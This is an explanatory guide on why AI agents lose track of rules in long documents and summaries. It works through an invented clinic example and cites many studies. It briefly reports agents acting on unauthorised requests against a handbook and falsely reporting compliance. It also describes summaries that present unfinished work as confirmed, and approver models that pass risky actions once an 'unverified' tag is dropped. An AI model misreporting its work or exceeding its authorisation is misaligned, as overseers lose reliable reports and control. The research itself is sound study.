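Companies often give agents a long policy document and expect them to follow it throughout a job. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 65 tasks in finance, medical billing, insurance, logistics and human resources. The rules and limits in the company handbooks change from task to task, so a model can't rely on policies it has seen before.

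The agents lost details of the rules over long jobs, and they let plausible but unauthorised requests override the handbook. Some carried out a required check and then acted against its result, and some reported that they had complied when they hadn't. The number of rules can't explain all of these failures. An agent that checks a limit and then exceeds it has already found the relevant rule, so shortening the handbook may not help. The clinic's manager would need to look at the step between checking the licence date and writing the export date.

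### A second task in the same request

A model can become less likely to follow even a single instruction when it has other work to do. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) compares this to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Mittal started with 90 writing requests that each contained a formatting instruction, such as using only capital letters. He then added a second task and checked whether the response still followed the instruction.

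The table shows how often it did. The first figure in each pair is for the original request plus the second task, and the second figure is for a prompt with a prominent heading and a reminder.

| Second task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| One trivia question | 82% → 93% | 83% → 92% | 88% → 92% |
| One arithmetic problem | 84% → 95% | 79% → 92% | 82% → 90% |
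| Three arithmetic problems | 71% → 96% | 84% → 100% | 84% → 100% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 67% → 93% | 72% → 100% | 70% → 98% |
| Summary of a news article | 78% → 98% | 79% → 100% | 87% → 100% |

Compliance fell in every case without the reminder, though not steadily. DeepSeek did better with three arithmetic problems than with one. The figures for five problems are also rough, with a plausible range of 54% to 80% for o4-mini.

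Instructions about the end of the response were among the most fragile. When one arithmetic problem was added, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with instructions to avoid certain words hardly fell. Mittal suggests that a model has to apply a prohibition at every token, whereas a closing phrase matters only after hundreds of tokens of other work. Each type of instruction was tested with only six requests, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain.

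Many of the failures may also be misunderstandings about which task the instruction covered. In one case, the model was asked to write a rap song ending in "Peace!" with no words after it, and then to summarize a news article. It ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The checker counted this as a failure because the whole response didn't end with "Peace!", but a person might well have responded the same way as the model.

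Mittal inspected 187 responses in which the model completed the second task but broke an instruction it had followed without that task. Going by the paper's descriptions, 169 of them followed the instruction in one part and broke it in another. These failures point more to a mistake about where the instruction applied than to a failure to remember it.

The licence condition is also a deferred instruction, since it matters only when the model reaches the export line. But its scope is clear, because the export still has to finish by 30 June if the manager asks for a schedule and a budget together. She can ask for the budget first in half of the runs and the schedule first in the other half. If the export is late more often when the budget comes first, writing the budget is probably making the model less likely to follow the condition.

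### What the reminder changed

The recovery to 90% or more may not be due to the reminder, because the prompts with the reminder also dropped the original writing task and kept only the formatting instruction and the second task. For example, one original prompt asked for an article about conflict in sports teams, all in capitals, followed by a trivia question. The reminder version asked only for the answer to a trivia question, in capitals.

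The model therefore had one task instead of two, and the instruction could only apply to that one. Its responses were also shorter, averaging 317 tokens instead of 624 with one arithmetic problem. The heading and reminder may have helped, but this comparison can't separate their effect from the effect of removing a task.

A second experiment by Mittal measured the effect of the reminder alone. Each prompt had between one and five formatting instructions and up to three arithmetic problems, with or without a final sentence telling the model to remember all the instructions. That sentence raised the share of responses that followed every instruction by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The change for individual combinations ranged from a gain of 30 points to a loss of 30, but each combination had only ten prompts with the reminder and ten without.

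Small samples also make it hard to tell whether these instructions became harder to follow as they accumulated. With no arithmetic, o4-mini followed a single instruction in all 20 tests and five instructions together in 55%. The observed single-instruction rate of 100% gives an independence baseline of 100% for five instructions, but 20 successes out of 20 are also compatible with a true rate as low as 86%, which gives a baseline of about 47% (0.86^5).

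The generic sentence didn't repeat the instructions themselves, and repeating them may work better. Kutomanov's review describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which formatting requirements built up over conversations of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The models also no longer had to find requirements scattered over the conversation, so the gain doesn't come only from drawing attention to them. The manager should test "Remember all the conditions in the plan" against "Remember that nobody can read the records after 30 June".

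Mittal also reports the opposite effect, in which a formatting instruction harms the second task. When o4-mini had one arithmetic problem to solve, its accuracy fell from 93% to 86% with a formatting instruction. The paper's larger drop, from 93% to 27%, compares one problem without the instruction to three problems with it, so it doesn't isolate the instruction's effect.

Mittal didn't test three problems without the instruction. If a response counted as correct only when all three answers were right, independent errors would give an accuracy of about 81%, so something else probably contributed to the 27%. Load alone is a poor explanation, because accuracy was 54% with five problems, twice as high as with three.

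### More turns with the rule still visible

A model may follow a rule less reliably as a conversation goes on, even when compaction hasn't removed the rule. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested this with constraints taken from real conversations and simulated users. Kutomanov reports that over 50 turns, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several. When the user introduced the constraints one after another, it fell by more than 40%. Replacing a constraint partway through brought accuracy back to its starting level, but accuracy then declined faster. A model judged the replies, so part of the decline could come from the judge.

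Each turn adds tokens, but the number of turns and the number of tokens can have separate effects. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found that the number of tokens predicted failures and that the number of turns added nothing measurable to the prediction. To separate the two effects, the manager can compare one long message with 20 short exchanges of the same total length. If both give the same export dates, the turns themselves aren't the cause.

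### Do prohibitions fade faster than duties?

Gamage's main claim is that prohibitions lose their influence on a model as a conversation gets longer, while duties keep theirs. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session. On turn 2, they read a policy file with three duties and five prohibitions about formatting. After five to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against these rules.

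In the most quoted result, compliance fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. It comes from one prohibition, on bullet points, in one model, Mistral Large 3. Gamage recorded results for individual rules in four of the 12 models. This table gives their compliance at turn 5 and turn 25, in the sessions without extra tool descriptions:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
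|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty: end with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% | 100% → 100% |
| Duty: begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Duty: include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
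| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The models obeyed most of the prohibitions. The clear exceptions were the rules against bullet points and, in Mistral, code blocks, both of which a model is likely to use in a technical report. Two of the four models also followed one duty unreliably. These results fit a narrower explanation, that models gradually stop following rules that go against a strong habit. The rule on bullet points also isn't a pure prohibition, since the policy file words it as "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points."

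Earlier replies may also have influenced later ones. After a model has begun ten replies with "STATUS:", its context contains ten examples to copy. Avoiding bullet points leaves no such visible pattern, and once the model has used them, those replies become examples of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from a loss of attention to the policy file.

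A preregistered study tried to replicate the result with DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1,800 sessions and found the opposite. At a conversation depth of 10, the model complied with duties in 0% of sessions and with prohibitions in 39%. This counts against a general rule that duties last longer, but it doesn't show that prohibitions do, because the model may never have followed the duties in the first place. The filler conversation also repeated words from the constraints, so longer sessions contained more accidental reminders.

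Mittal's finding that prohibitions are robust doesn't contradict Gamage's, because it concerns a single response in which the instruction is at most about a thousand tokens away. Vasileva similarly found that models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% on average across all the lists. But prohibitions vary widely in difficulty. Models avoided a forbidden letter only about half the time, even when that was the only constraint.

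An experiment that could settle the dispute would need four features:

1. **The same requirement in both forms.** "The export must finish by 30 June" and "Do not schedule any part of the export after 30 June" allow exactly the same schedules.
2. **Equal habits.** The researchers would measure how often a model meets each requirement without any rule, and compare rules with similar rates.
3. **Controlled earlier replies.** Every model would continue from the same prepared conversation, once with examples of compliance and once without any relevant examples.
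4. **Several depths and models.** The first measurement would come immediately after the rule, to show whether the model followed it at all.

If compliance with the prohibition still declined faster under these conditions, the form of the rule would be a likely cause. If removing the earlier examples eliminated the difference, copying would be the better explanation.

The manager can run a small version by adding one of the two sentences to the plan and asking for the schedule either immediately or after 20 turns of unrelated discussion. Fifty runs of each of the four combinations should reveal a large difference. The original licence sentence is neither a duty nor a prohibition, so she should include it as a third version.

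### Drift that levels off

A model may follow a rule less closely as a conversation goes on without ever ignoring it completely. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied three open models that played customers with a particular goal. After each turn, they used KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. KL divergence is 0 when the two models give every token the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge.

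The divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing with each turn. To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the divergence at turn *t*. If *b* is negative, divergence tends to move toward $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the level to 17.6.

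Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative *b* as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. Random variation around a constant average would also make *b* negative, so the fit is evidence of a stable level but not necessarily of a force. The conversations were also short, and a model can differ from GPT-4.1 without breaking a rule.

Compliance can also level off at a rate that is too low. Mistral's compliance with the rule on bullet points fell by 36 points between turns 5 and 13 and by only 17 over the next 12 turns, but by turn 25 the model broke the rule in four reports out of five. The manager should therefore measure how often the schedule finishes the export by 30 June when the conversation has run for 1, 5, 10 and 20 turns. If the rate settles at 60%, a longer conversation may do little further harm, but two schedules in five will still lose the records.

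## Review a generated document for buried facts

The tests so far check how the model read the clinic's plan, but not the plan itself. A model also wrote that plan, and a generated document can state a decisive constraint in full yet leave it easy to miss, whether the next reader is a model asked for a schedule or a manager with ten minutes to spare.

Suppose the model wrote the plan from a folder of contracts and emails, including the old system's licence agreement. It could have hidden the licence date in five ways, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

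| How a document hides a fact | In the clinic's plan | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal emphasis | The licence gets one sentence, like the hosting agreement and the backup drives next to it | Mostly a hypothesis |
| Great length | The sentence is 25 tokens out of 20,000 | Experiments with models, but a hypothesis for people |
| Softened wording | "Access to older records may be affected from July" | A few examples, and measurements of similar changes |
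| Separation from the step it governs | The licence is on page 17 and the export step is on page 9 | One single-author study, mostly of small models |
| Omission from the opening summary | The first page covers aims, phases and costs | Experiments with short summaries of other kinds of text |

A direct test of equal emphasis would compare two versions of a plan with the same facts, one of which gives every topic the same space. The closest evidence comes from experiments on compaction by Wang and colleagues, in which constraints labelled as important survived more often. That suggests emphasis affects a model's behavior, but it doesn't show how often a uniform layout makes a reader miss something.

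Long documents are a problem for people mainly because they take time to read. At 250 words a minute, the clinic's plan takes an hour, so a busy manager may read only the first page and the schedule, and miss the licence date if it is in neither.

### Which facts a short summary keeps

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, studied what models treat as important. They had 13 models summarise 581 clinical trial abstracts, research paper sections and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. A model has to leave more out of a shorter summary, and the researchers assume that it first drops what it treats as least important.

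For each kind of document, they drew up questions that a summary might answer, such as which condition a trial treated. They took the answer from the full document, split it into separate claims, and measured how much of it each summary contained:

$$f(t,s)=\frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a\in A_t}e(a,s)$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of claims in the full answer to question *t*, and $e(a,s)$ is 1 if summary *s* supports claim *a* and 0 otherwise. A summary that supports three of six claims scores 0.5.

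Even 10-word summaries of the clinical trials included the topic of the study and the condition being treated, but whether the results were statistically significant mostly appeared only in summaries of at least 100 words. Three physicians each rated the question about statistical results 5, the top score, and one called it the main thing physicians look for. Based on how the models' summaries treated it, the question scored 2.5 on the same scale.

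The correlation between the experts' ratings and the content of the summaries averaged 0.24 across all four sets of documents, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relation. A baseline that picked content at random reached 0.22, so the average model hardly did better. But the experts disagreed with one another, especially about research papers, and they rated questions without a particular reader's task in mind. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

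Each model was very consistent in what it left out, and different models tended to leave out similar things. A second summary is therefore a weak check on the first, because it may well omit the same fact. Asking the model what matters is also a weak check, because models' direct ratings of how much each question mattered had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what the same models put in their summaries.

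The clinic's opening summary might cover a 15,000-word plan in 100 words. The plan's aims and phases correspond to a trial's topic, and a licence date is a detail. So the summary might well leave out the date, although the experiment didn't include project plans or measure deadlines.

### Facts from the middle of a long source

The model may also leave a fact out of the plan because it was in the middle of a long contract. *ARC* (2025) found that every model tested drew more on the beginning and end of long legal cases than on the middle, while human summaries followed no fixed pattern. In a second collection of documents, the human summaries drew on the beginning, middle and end in much the same proportions as the models' did, so the middle may have contained less worth keeping. Without the human summaries for comparison, the models' lighter use of the middle could look like a mistake.

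*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found the same gap in the passages that models select as evidence for a summary. Training on shuffled documents could reduce the gap, though with some loss of quality in the evidence and citations. Another approach is to summarise each part of a source separately and combine the summaries. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that earlier attempts at this had varying success.

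The effect can be very small. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), which used product reviews and news material, the average similarity of summaries to the beginning of the source ranged from 0.828 to 0.860, and to the middle from 0.822 to 0.842. Depending on the model and dataset, between 4.0% and 7.6% of summaries were at least 5% more similar to the beginning than to the middle. The middle of a source is a good place to look for a missing fact, but summaries can also omit facts near the start.

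### When the limit drops out of the wording

A fact can reach the document and lose the part that makes it a constraint. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- A statement about a particular group becomes a statement about everyone.
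- A past result becomes a present fact.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One original text reported that a diabetes drug, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

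| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction worsened the results for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but didn't test, that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

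They also compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with medical experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 7.7. This comparison included only GPT models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts.

The figures overstate how often a summary would mislead someone. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a broader conclusion, and many readers would hardly notice the difference. The researchers also didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

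The same kind of change could remove the clinic's constraint. If the licence agreement allows access to the old records until 30 June, the plan might say "The clinic has a licence to read its old records." That is true when the model writes it, but without the date it no longer limits the export.

Softening changes a fact in the opposite direction. For example, "nobody can read the records" becomes "access may be affected", so a warning that should stop the work becomes something to bear in mind. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that compaction can weaken rules too. In one medical case, a physician checking a generated summary noticed that a patient's narrowed heart valve was "severe" in the cardiology note but "moderate" in the summary.

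### Omissions in medical records

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians in San Diego tried a tool that summarises patients' notes, and commented on 147 of its summaries. Missing information came up 46 times, and invented or wrong information only five times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although the notes mentioned it.

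The physicians also made 71 positive comments, so they often found the tool useful. Some of the omissions were caused by the tool's token limit rather than poor selection. The tool used the original 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output together, so it sometimes couldn't include all of the relevant notes.

Newer models still omit a lot. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, gave two models the early notes on 256 patients with acute poisoning. Each model wrote a record of each patient's first ward round with a senior physician. Three emergency physicians scored these records and the real ones without knowing who had written them.

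| Written by | Quality score, out of 25 | Omissions per record | Inventions per record | Records with potential for permanent harm or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 24.14 | 1.62 | 0.26 | 8 |
| Physicians | 23.86 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.30 | 1.45 | 0.24 | 5 |

DeepSeek had the best quality score and the most omissions. It led on quality because it wrote more fully than the physicians about other possible diagnoses and the patient's outlook. Both models typically left out changes in vital signs and important findings from abdominal examinations, while the physicians typically left out minor findings from scans.

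The counts in the last column are too small to rank the three models. The records came from one hospital, and each model wrote each record only once. But the result is a good reason not to use a quality score to test for missing facts.

Two other comparisons suggest that omission rates depend on the task and on what counts as an omission. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 emergency visits. According to Kahl and colleagues, 47% of the summaries omitted something clinically relevant, though the potential for harm from individual errors was low on average. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, reviewers preferred the model's summary to the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it hadn't left out important information. Models don't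 always omit more than people do, so documents written by people need checking too.

Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. A reader may question a false statement because it is on the page, but can notice an omission only by already knowing the fact or checking the source.

### When "unverified" disappears

A handover note can also keep a claim but omit whether anyone has confirmed it. Hu's *Silence Is Endorsement* (July 2026) tested how this omission affects a model that approves or refuses actions on behalf of others. The 40 test actions, which included giving a contractor access to a company's data, would each be fine with proper authorisation but risky without it.

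One version of the note read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized", and the other read only "this action is authorized". The table shows how often five of the 11 models approved the action.

| Model | Marked as unverified | Marker removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 99.5% |
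| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |

Removing the marker made a large difference for every model in the table except Mistral, which approved everything with or without it. The shorter note also leaves out who made the claim, but the marker seems to matter more. When the note kept the source and replaced "UNVERIFIED" with "requester-reported", Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87% of the actions. Naming the source of a claim therefore doesn't replace stating that nobody has checked it.

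Hu then checked whether ordinary summaries drop the status unintentionally, using two strong models as graders. Of 60 summaries, 10 to 13% dropped the status and 17% dropped or weakened it. Of 250 shorter notes written for an agent's memory, 36 to 90% dropped it, depending on the model.

Three models approved 57 to 81% of the risky actions when the original claim reached them through a summary and then a memory note, compared with 0 to 5% when the marker was intact. But with the marker intact, they also refused 47 to 100% of harmless requests, and after the two rewrites they refused none. The marker made the models more cautious about everything without helping them tell risky requests from harmless ones.

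This study also has the best evidence on separating a warning from the claim it qualifies. With a better summariser, wording about the status survived 98% of the time instead of 59%, but the two models tested still approved 43 to 48% of the risky actions. Typical summaries began with the claim that the action was authorised and ended with "Verification not available". Adding an "unverified" tag at the end of the finished notes lowered approval by 15 to 27 points, but it remained well above the level with the original marker. A warning next to the claim seems to work better than the same warning further away, although the rewritten notes also differed from the originals in other ways. Hu, the only author, wrote the 40 actions by hand and mostly tested small open models.

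### Unfinished work recorded as finished

Status can also change in the record of a job. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes this happening in Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic programming tool. Some commands timed out after printing part of their output. The session summary recorded the partial output as confirmed results, and later sessions relied on those results without rechecking them. The report documents one type of failure in one tool, so it's evidence that this can happen, but not of how often.

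At the clinic, a trial export might stop after 4,000 of 18,000 records. If someone writes "trial export done, records readable" in the handover note, the next reader will assume all 18,000 are safe.

*Slipstream* (2026) describes an agent that was searching the web for a particular person. Before its history was summarised, the agent had partly verified one candidate, Tom, and had not yet checked two others. After the summary, it went on to the next candidate and never finished verifying Tom, which led to an error.

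Larger experiments suggest that this problem isn't limited to old or small models. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 12 recent models shorten the histories of 200 half-finished tasks to about a tenth of their length. With the full history, an agent had solved every task in all three attempts. With the shortened histories, it finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% when Claude Opus 5 had done the shortening. The agent was allowed no more steps than its original successful run had taken, so the tight limit may have caused some of the failures.

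A summary turned a tentative finding into a settled one in 57% of the runs that ended too early and 46% of those that ran out of steps. All of these runs failed, so the comparison can't show how many failures the error caused, but it fits the idea that an agent stops checking when a question is recorded as settled in its notes.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced 29 of 35 failed runs to a specific entry in the agent's summary that the agent had followed. In 15 of those runs, the entry restated the task but changed its meaning. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary described the task as sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's note.

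The 35 failures came from only ten types of task, so they amount to fewer than 35 independent cases. The study does show that open to-do items deserve the most suspicion in a summary. An automatic check found no source for 67.7% of them, compared with 11.1% of the constraints and 3.4% of the exact names and numbers. The check was strict, so the true shares are probably lower.

### A review that starts from the source

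These failures suggest that a reviewer should read the sources before the generated document. If the clinic's manager starts with the plan, she can check only what the model included in it.

1. **List the decisive facts.** Before opening the plan, she goes through the contracts and emails, including the middle pages. For each fact, she asks whether the move would fail if everyone ignored it. A model can suggest candidates, but someone who knows the clinic should decide.
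2. **Check presence.** She looks for each fact in the plan, with its whole condition and not only a keyword from it.
3. **Check place.** She notes whether the fact is on the first page or only in a later section that many readers will skip.
4. **Check strength and status.** She compares the wording with the source, especially dates, numbers and words such as "must", "may" and "not". She also checks that the plan doesn't present something as confirmed when the source leaves it open.
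5. **Check the link.** She finds the step that the fact limits and sees whether the limit is stated there.

Here is how an invented review might turn out:

| Decisive fact in the sources | Present | Place | Strength and status | Link to the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the old records after 30 June | Yes | Page 17 only | Same as the source | None |
| The new supplier must approve the file format before the import | Yes | First page | Softened to "should ideally approve" | Yes |
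| The trial export stopped after 4,000 of 18,000 records | Partly | Page 12 | Changed to "trial export done" | Yes |
| Staff must have a printed list of allergies during the move | No | | | |

Each of these four facts needs a correction. A keyword search would find three of them, which might make the plan seem nearly complete.

The manager should then check in the other direction, from the plan to the sources, to catch statements with no basis. Min and Chen automated this kind of check with software that removes every summary entry for which it finds no source. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9%, depending on the test and the model. But deleting entries can't add a fact that the summary left out, so the manager still needs the list made from the sources.

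*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* uses a similar procedure for newborns' hospital records. Clinicians decided in advance what a good summary must contain, and a model then compared each item with the full chart. It sorted the failures into omissions, statements with no support in the chart, and contradictions of the chart. The clinic could use the same labels, because each kind of failure needs a different correction. Omitted facts have to be added, unsupported statements have to be removed or given a source, and contradictions require someone to find out which version is right.

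### Why average coverage misleads

People often score a summary by the share of facts it keeps. If the plan keeps 19 facts out of 20, it scores 95%, whether the missing fact is the licence date or the colour of the labels.

One correction is to give each fact a weight $w_i$ for how much depends on it:

$$\text{weighted coverage}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 if the document keeps fact *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the licence date counts 100 times as much as each of the other 19 facts, so the total weight is 119. A plan that loses only the licence date keeps 16% of the weight (19 of 119), while one that loses only the label colours keeps 99% (118 of 119).

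This score's weakness is that someone has to choose the weights, and nobody can measure which choice is right. If the licence date counted ten times as much as the others, the first plan would score 66%, and at 1,000 times it would score 2%. The weights are useful for showing how far the plain average can mislead, but for a decision it's simpler to treat decisive facts separately. If any of them is missing, weakened or cut off from its step, the plan isn't ready. The average can then describe the other facts.

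Partial credit causes a similar problem. A scorer might give half a point to "access may be affected from July" because it mentions access and roughly the right date, but that sentence is of very little use to a reader who is about to schedule the export.

### The clinic passage before and after

This is the invented paragraph on page 17, under the heading "Supplier arrangements":

> The clinic has several arrangements with its current supplier. The support contract renews every quarter, and the hosting agreement requires two weeks' notice of any change. The licence for the old system ends on 30 June, and nobody can read the records after that date. The clinic should also return two backup drives and update its list of supplier contacts.

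Everything in the document is correct. But the licence sentence looks like the sentences around it, doesn't mention the export, and comes under a heading that someone planning a schedule has little reason to read.

In the rewritten plan, the first page begins like this:

> **The export of the patient records must finish by 30 June.** The licence for the old system ends that day, and from 1 July nobody can read the records. The supplier confirmed the date in writing on 4 May.

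The export step on page 9 now includes the limit:

> **Export of records.** The export must finish by 30 June because nobody can read the records after that date. If preparation runs late, either the preparation must be shortened or the licence must be extended in writing before the export is postponed.

The new opening names the action that the date limits, so the reader doesn't have to work out how the licence relates to the export. The reason comes next, which helps if circumstances change. The last sentence gives the status of the date. If nobody had asked the supplier, it would need to read "Not yet confirmed with the supplier" and appear beside the date rather than in a list of open questions at the end.

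The export step also includes a sentence about the most likely conflict, which is preparation running over. Without it, a reader might treat the end of preparation as fixed and move the export instead.

The rewrite puts the date in three places, so if the supplier extends the licence and someone corrects only page 17, the plan will give conflicting dates. The manager should search for every mention whenever the date changes. She should also keep this treatment for the few facts that could make the move fail. With 20 facts in bold on the first page, the licence date would be as easy to miss as it was on page 17.

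## Choose a repair and test that it works

A repair helps only if it fits the cause. The table gives a first repair for each cause and the evidence for it.

| What the tests found | Repair to try first | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence was missing from the context | Store it outside the summary (pinning), or have the agent reopen the plan | Chen: no violations with pinned rules |
| The model couldn't find it | Have the model check the plan page by page | GPT-4o: 30% to 100% on lists of 100 students |
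| Position or length weakened it | Recite the relevant passages, then work from the copy | Mistral-7B: 35.5% to 66.7% on school maths |
| The model could repeat it but didn't act on it | Make it a required field, or have a second model review the draft | Reminders helped only some of Kruthof's models |
| Another passage outweighed it | State the limit at the step it governs | 93% average accuracy with the constraint next to the question |
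| Other tasks crowded it out | Ask for one thing at a time | Five added arithmetic problems cost 17 to 19 points |
| The document buried it | Put it on the first page and at the step | Labelling constraints as important: 24% to 38% survived a summary |

In the harder cases, the constraint is in the context and the model can find it, but the schedule still violates it.

### Where to put the sentence

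A token can draw only on the tokens before it, so placing a constraint before or after a document changes how the model can use it. If the export limit comes before the plan, the model can take it into account while processing every page. If the limit comes after the plan, the limit's vectors can draw on all 30 pages, and it is close to where the model starts writing. Putting the limit in both places should give both advantages.

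The developers disagree about where to put instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting long documents at the top, with the instructions and question below them. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may drop prohibitions, word counts and formatting rules that come too early in a complex request, and recommends putting the most critical restrictions last. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a 2025 model that doesn't reason before it answers, recommends putting instructions both above and below a long document. If they appear only once, it recommends putting them above, the opposite of Anthropic's advice.

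OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises stating each instruction once for the newer GPT-5.6. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut costs by 33 to 67%. Making a prompt leaner can also mean removing examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so these figures don't show whether repeating one critical sentence does any harm.

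The current guides give no figure for the effect of placement. An older Anthropic page gave a gain of "up to 30%" from putting the question at the end, which is a best case rather than a typical result.

Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, tested the effect of an instruction's placement. Seven models answered 300 medical multiple-choice questions with an instruction to work through eight headed sections, such as the facts, the best alternative and the final answer. The instruction appeared in the system message, before the question, after it, or in a combination of these places. A program checked whether each response properly completed all eight sections.

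| Place of the instruction | All eight sections complete | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | – | 60.9% |
| System message | 88.8% | 60.4% |
| Before the question | 92.6% | 59.6% |
| After the question | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| System message and before | 91.5% | 60.3% |
| System message and after | 94.5% | 60.6% |
| Before and after | 93.5% | 59.7% |
| All three places | 93.2% | 60.1% |

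On average, a second copy raised full completion from 90.2% to 93.2%. A single copy at the end had no general advantage, and a third copy added nothing. Repetition also made the models slightly more likely to commit to an answer before the section meant for it, which happened in 1.5% of responses with one copy, 2.3% with two and 3.1% with three. The gain may be hard for a reader to notice. In a blind comparison of 30 pairs that the program had counted as improvements, a person saw a difference in only ten. The questions were also far shorter than the clinic's plan, so the positions before and after the question were never 20,000 tokens apart.

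The best position also depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* compared the same block of 160 rules in the system message and in the user's message. Moving the rules to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and made no measurable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Elder and colleagues found no consistent link between an instruction's position in a list of up to ten and whether models followed it.

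Word order within the instruction may matter more. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested nine models on instructions that required exact counts, and moving the target later in the instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 percentage points. The paper didn't test deadlines, but putting the deadline before the reason is a sensible order to try first, as in "The export must finish by 30 June, because nobody can read the records after that date."

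A second copy of the licence sentence adds about 25 tokens, but the bigger risk is too much emphasis. Anthropic warns that phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST" can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use tools unnecessarily, and recommends ordinary wording instead. OpenAI reports that repeating "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions. Google describes the same problem with "do not infer", which can stop Gemini 3 from doing simple arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document.

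Software can also move an instruction without anyone editing it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the company's API now places top-level instructions after the input for GPT-6.2 and later models. OpenAI also charges less for the opening of a prompt when it can reuse earlier processing of the same text, so rules that rarely change are cheaper at the beginning. A developer who switches to GPT-6.2 should check the position of each critical rule and rerun the compliance test.

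### Sending the whole prompt twice

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested a simple way around the limit on looking ahead. They sent the entire prompt twice in a row, so every token in the second copy could draw on everything in the first.

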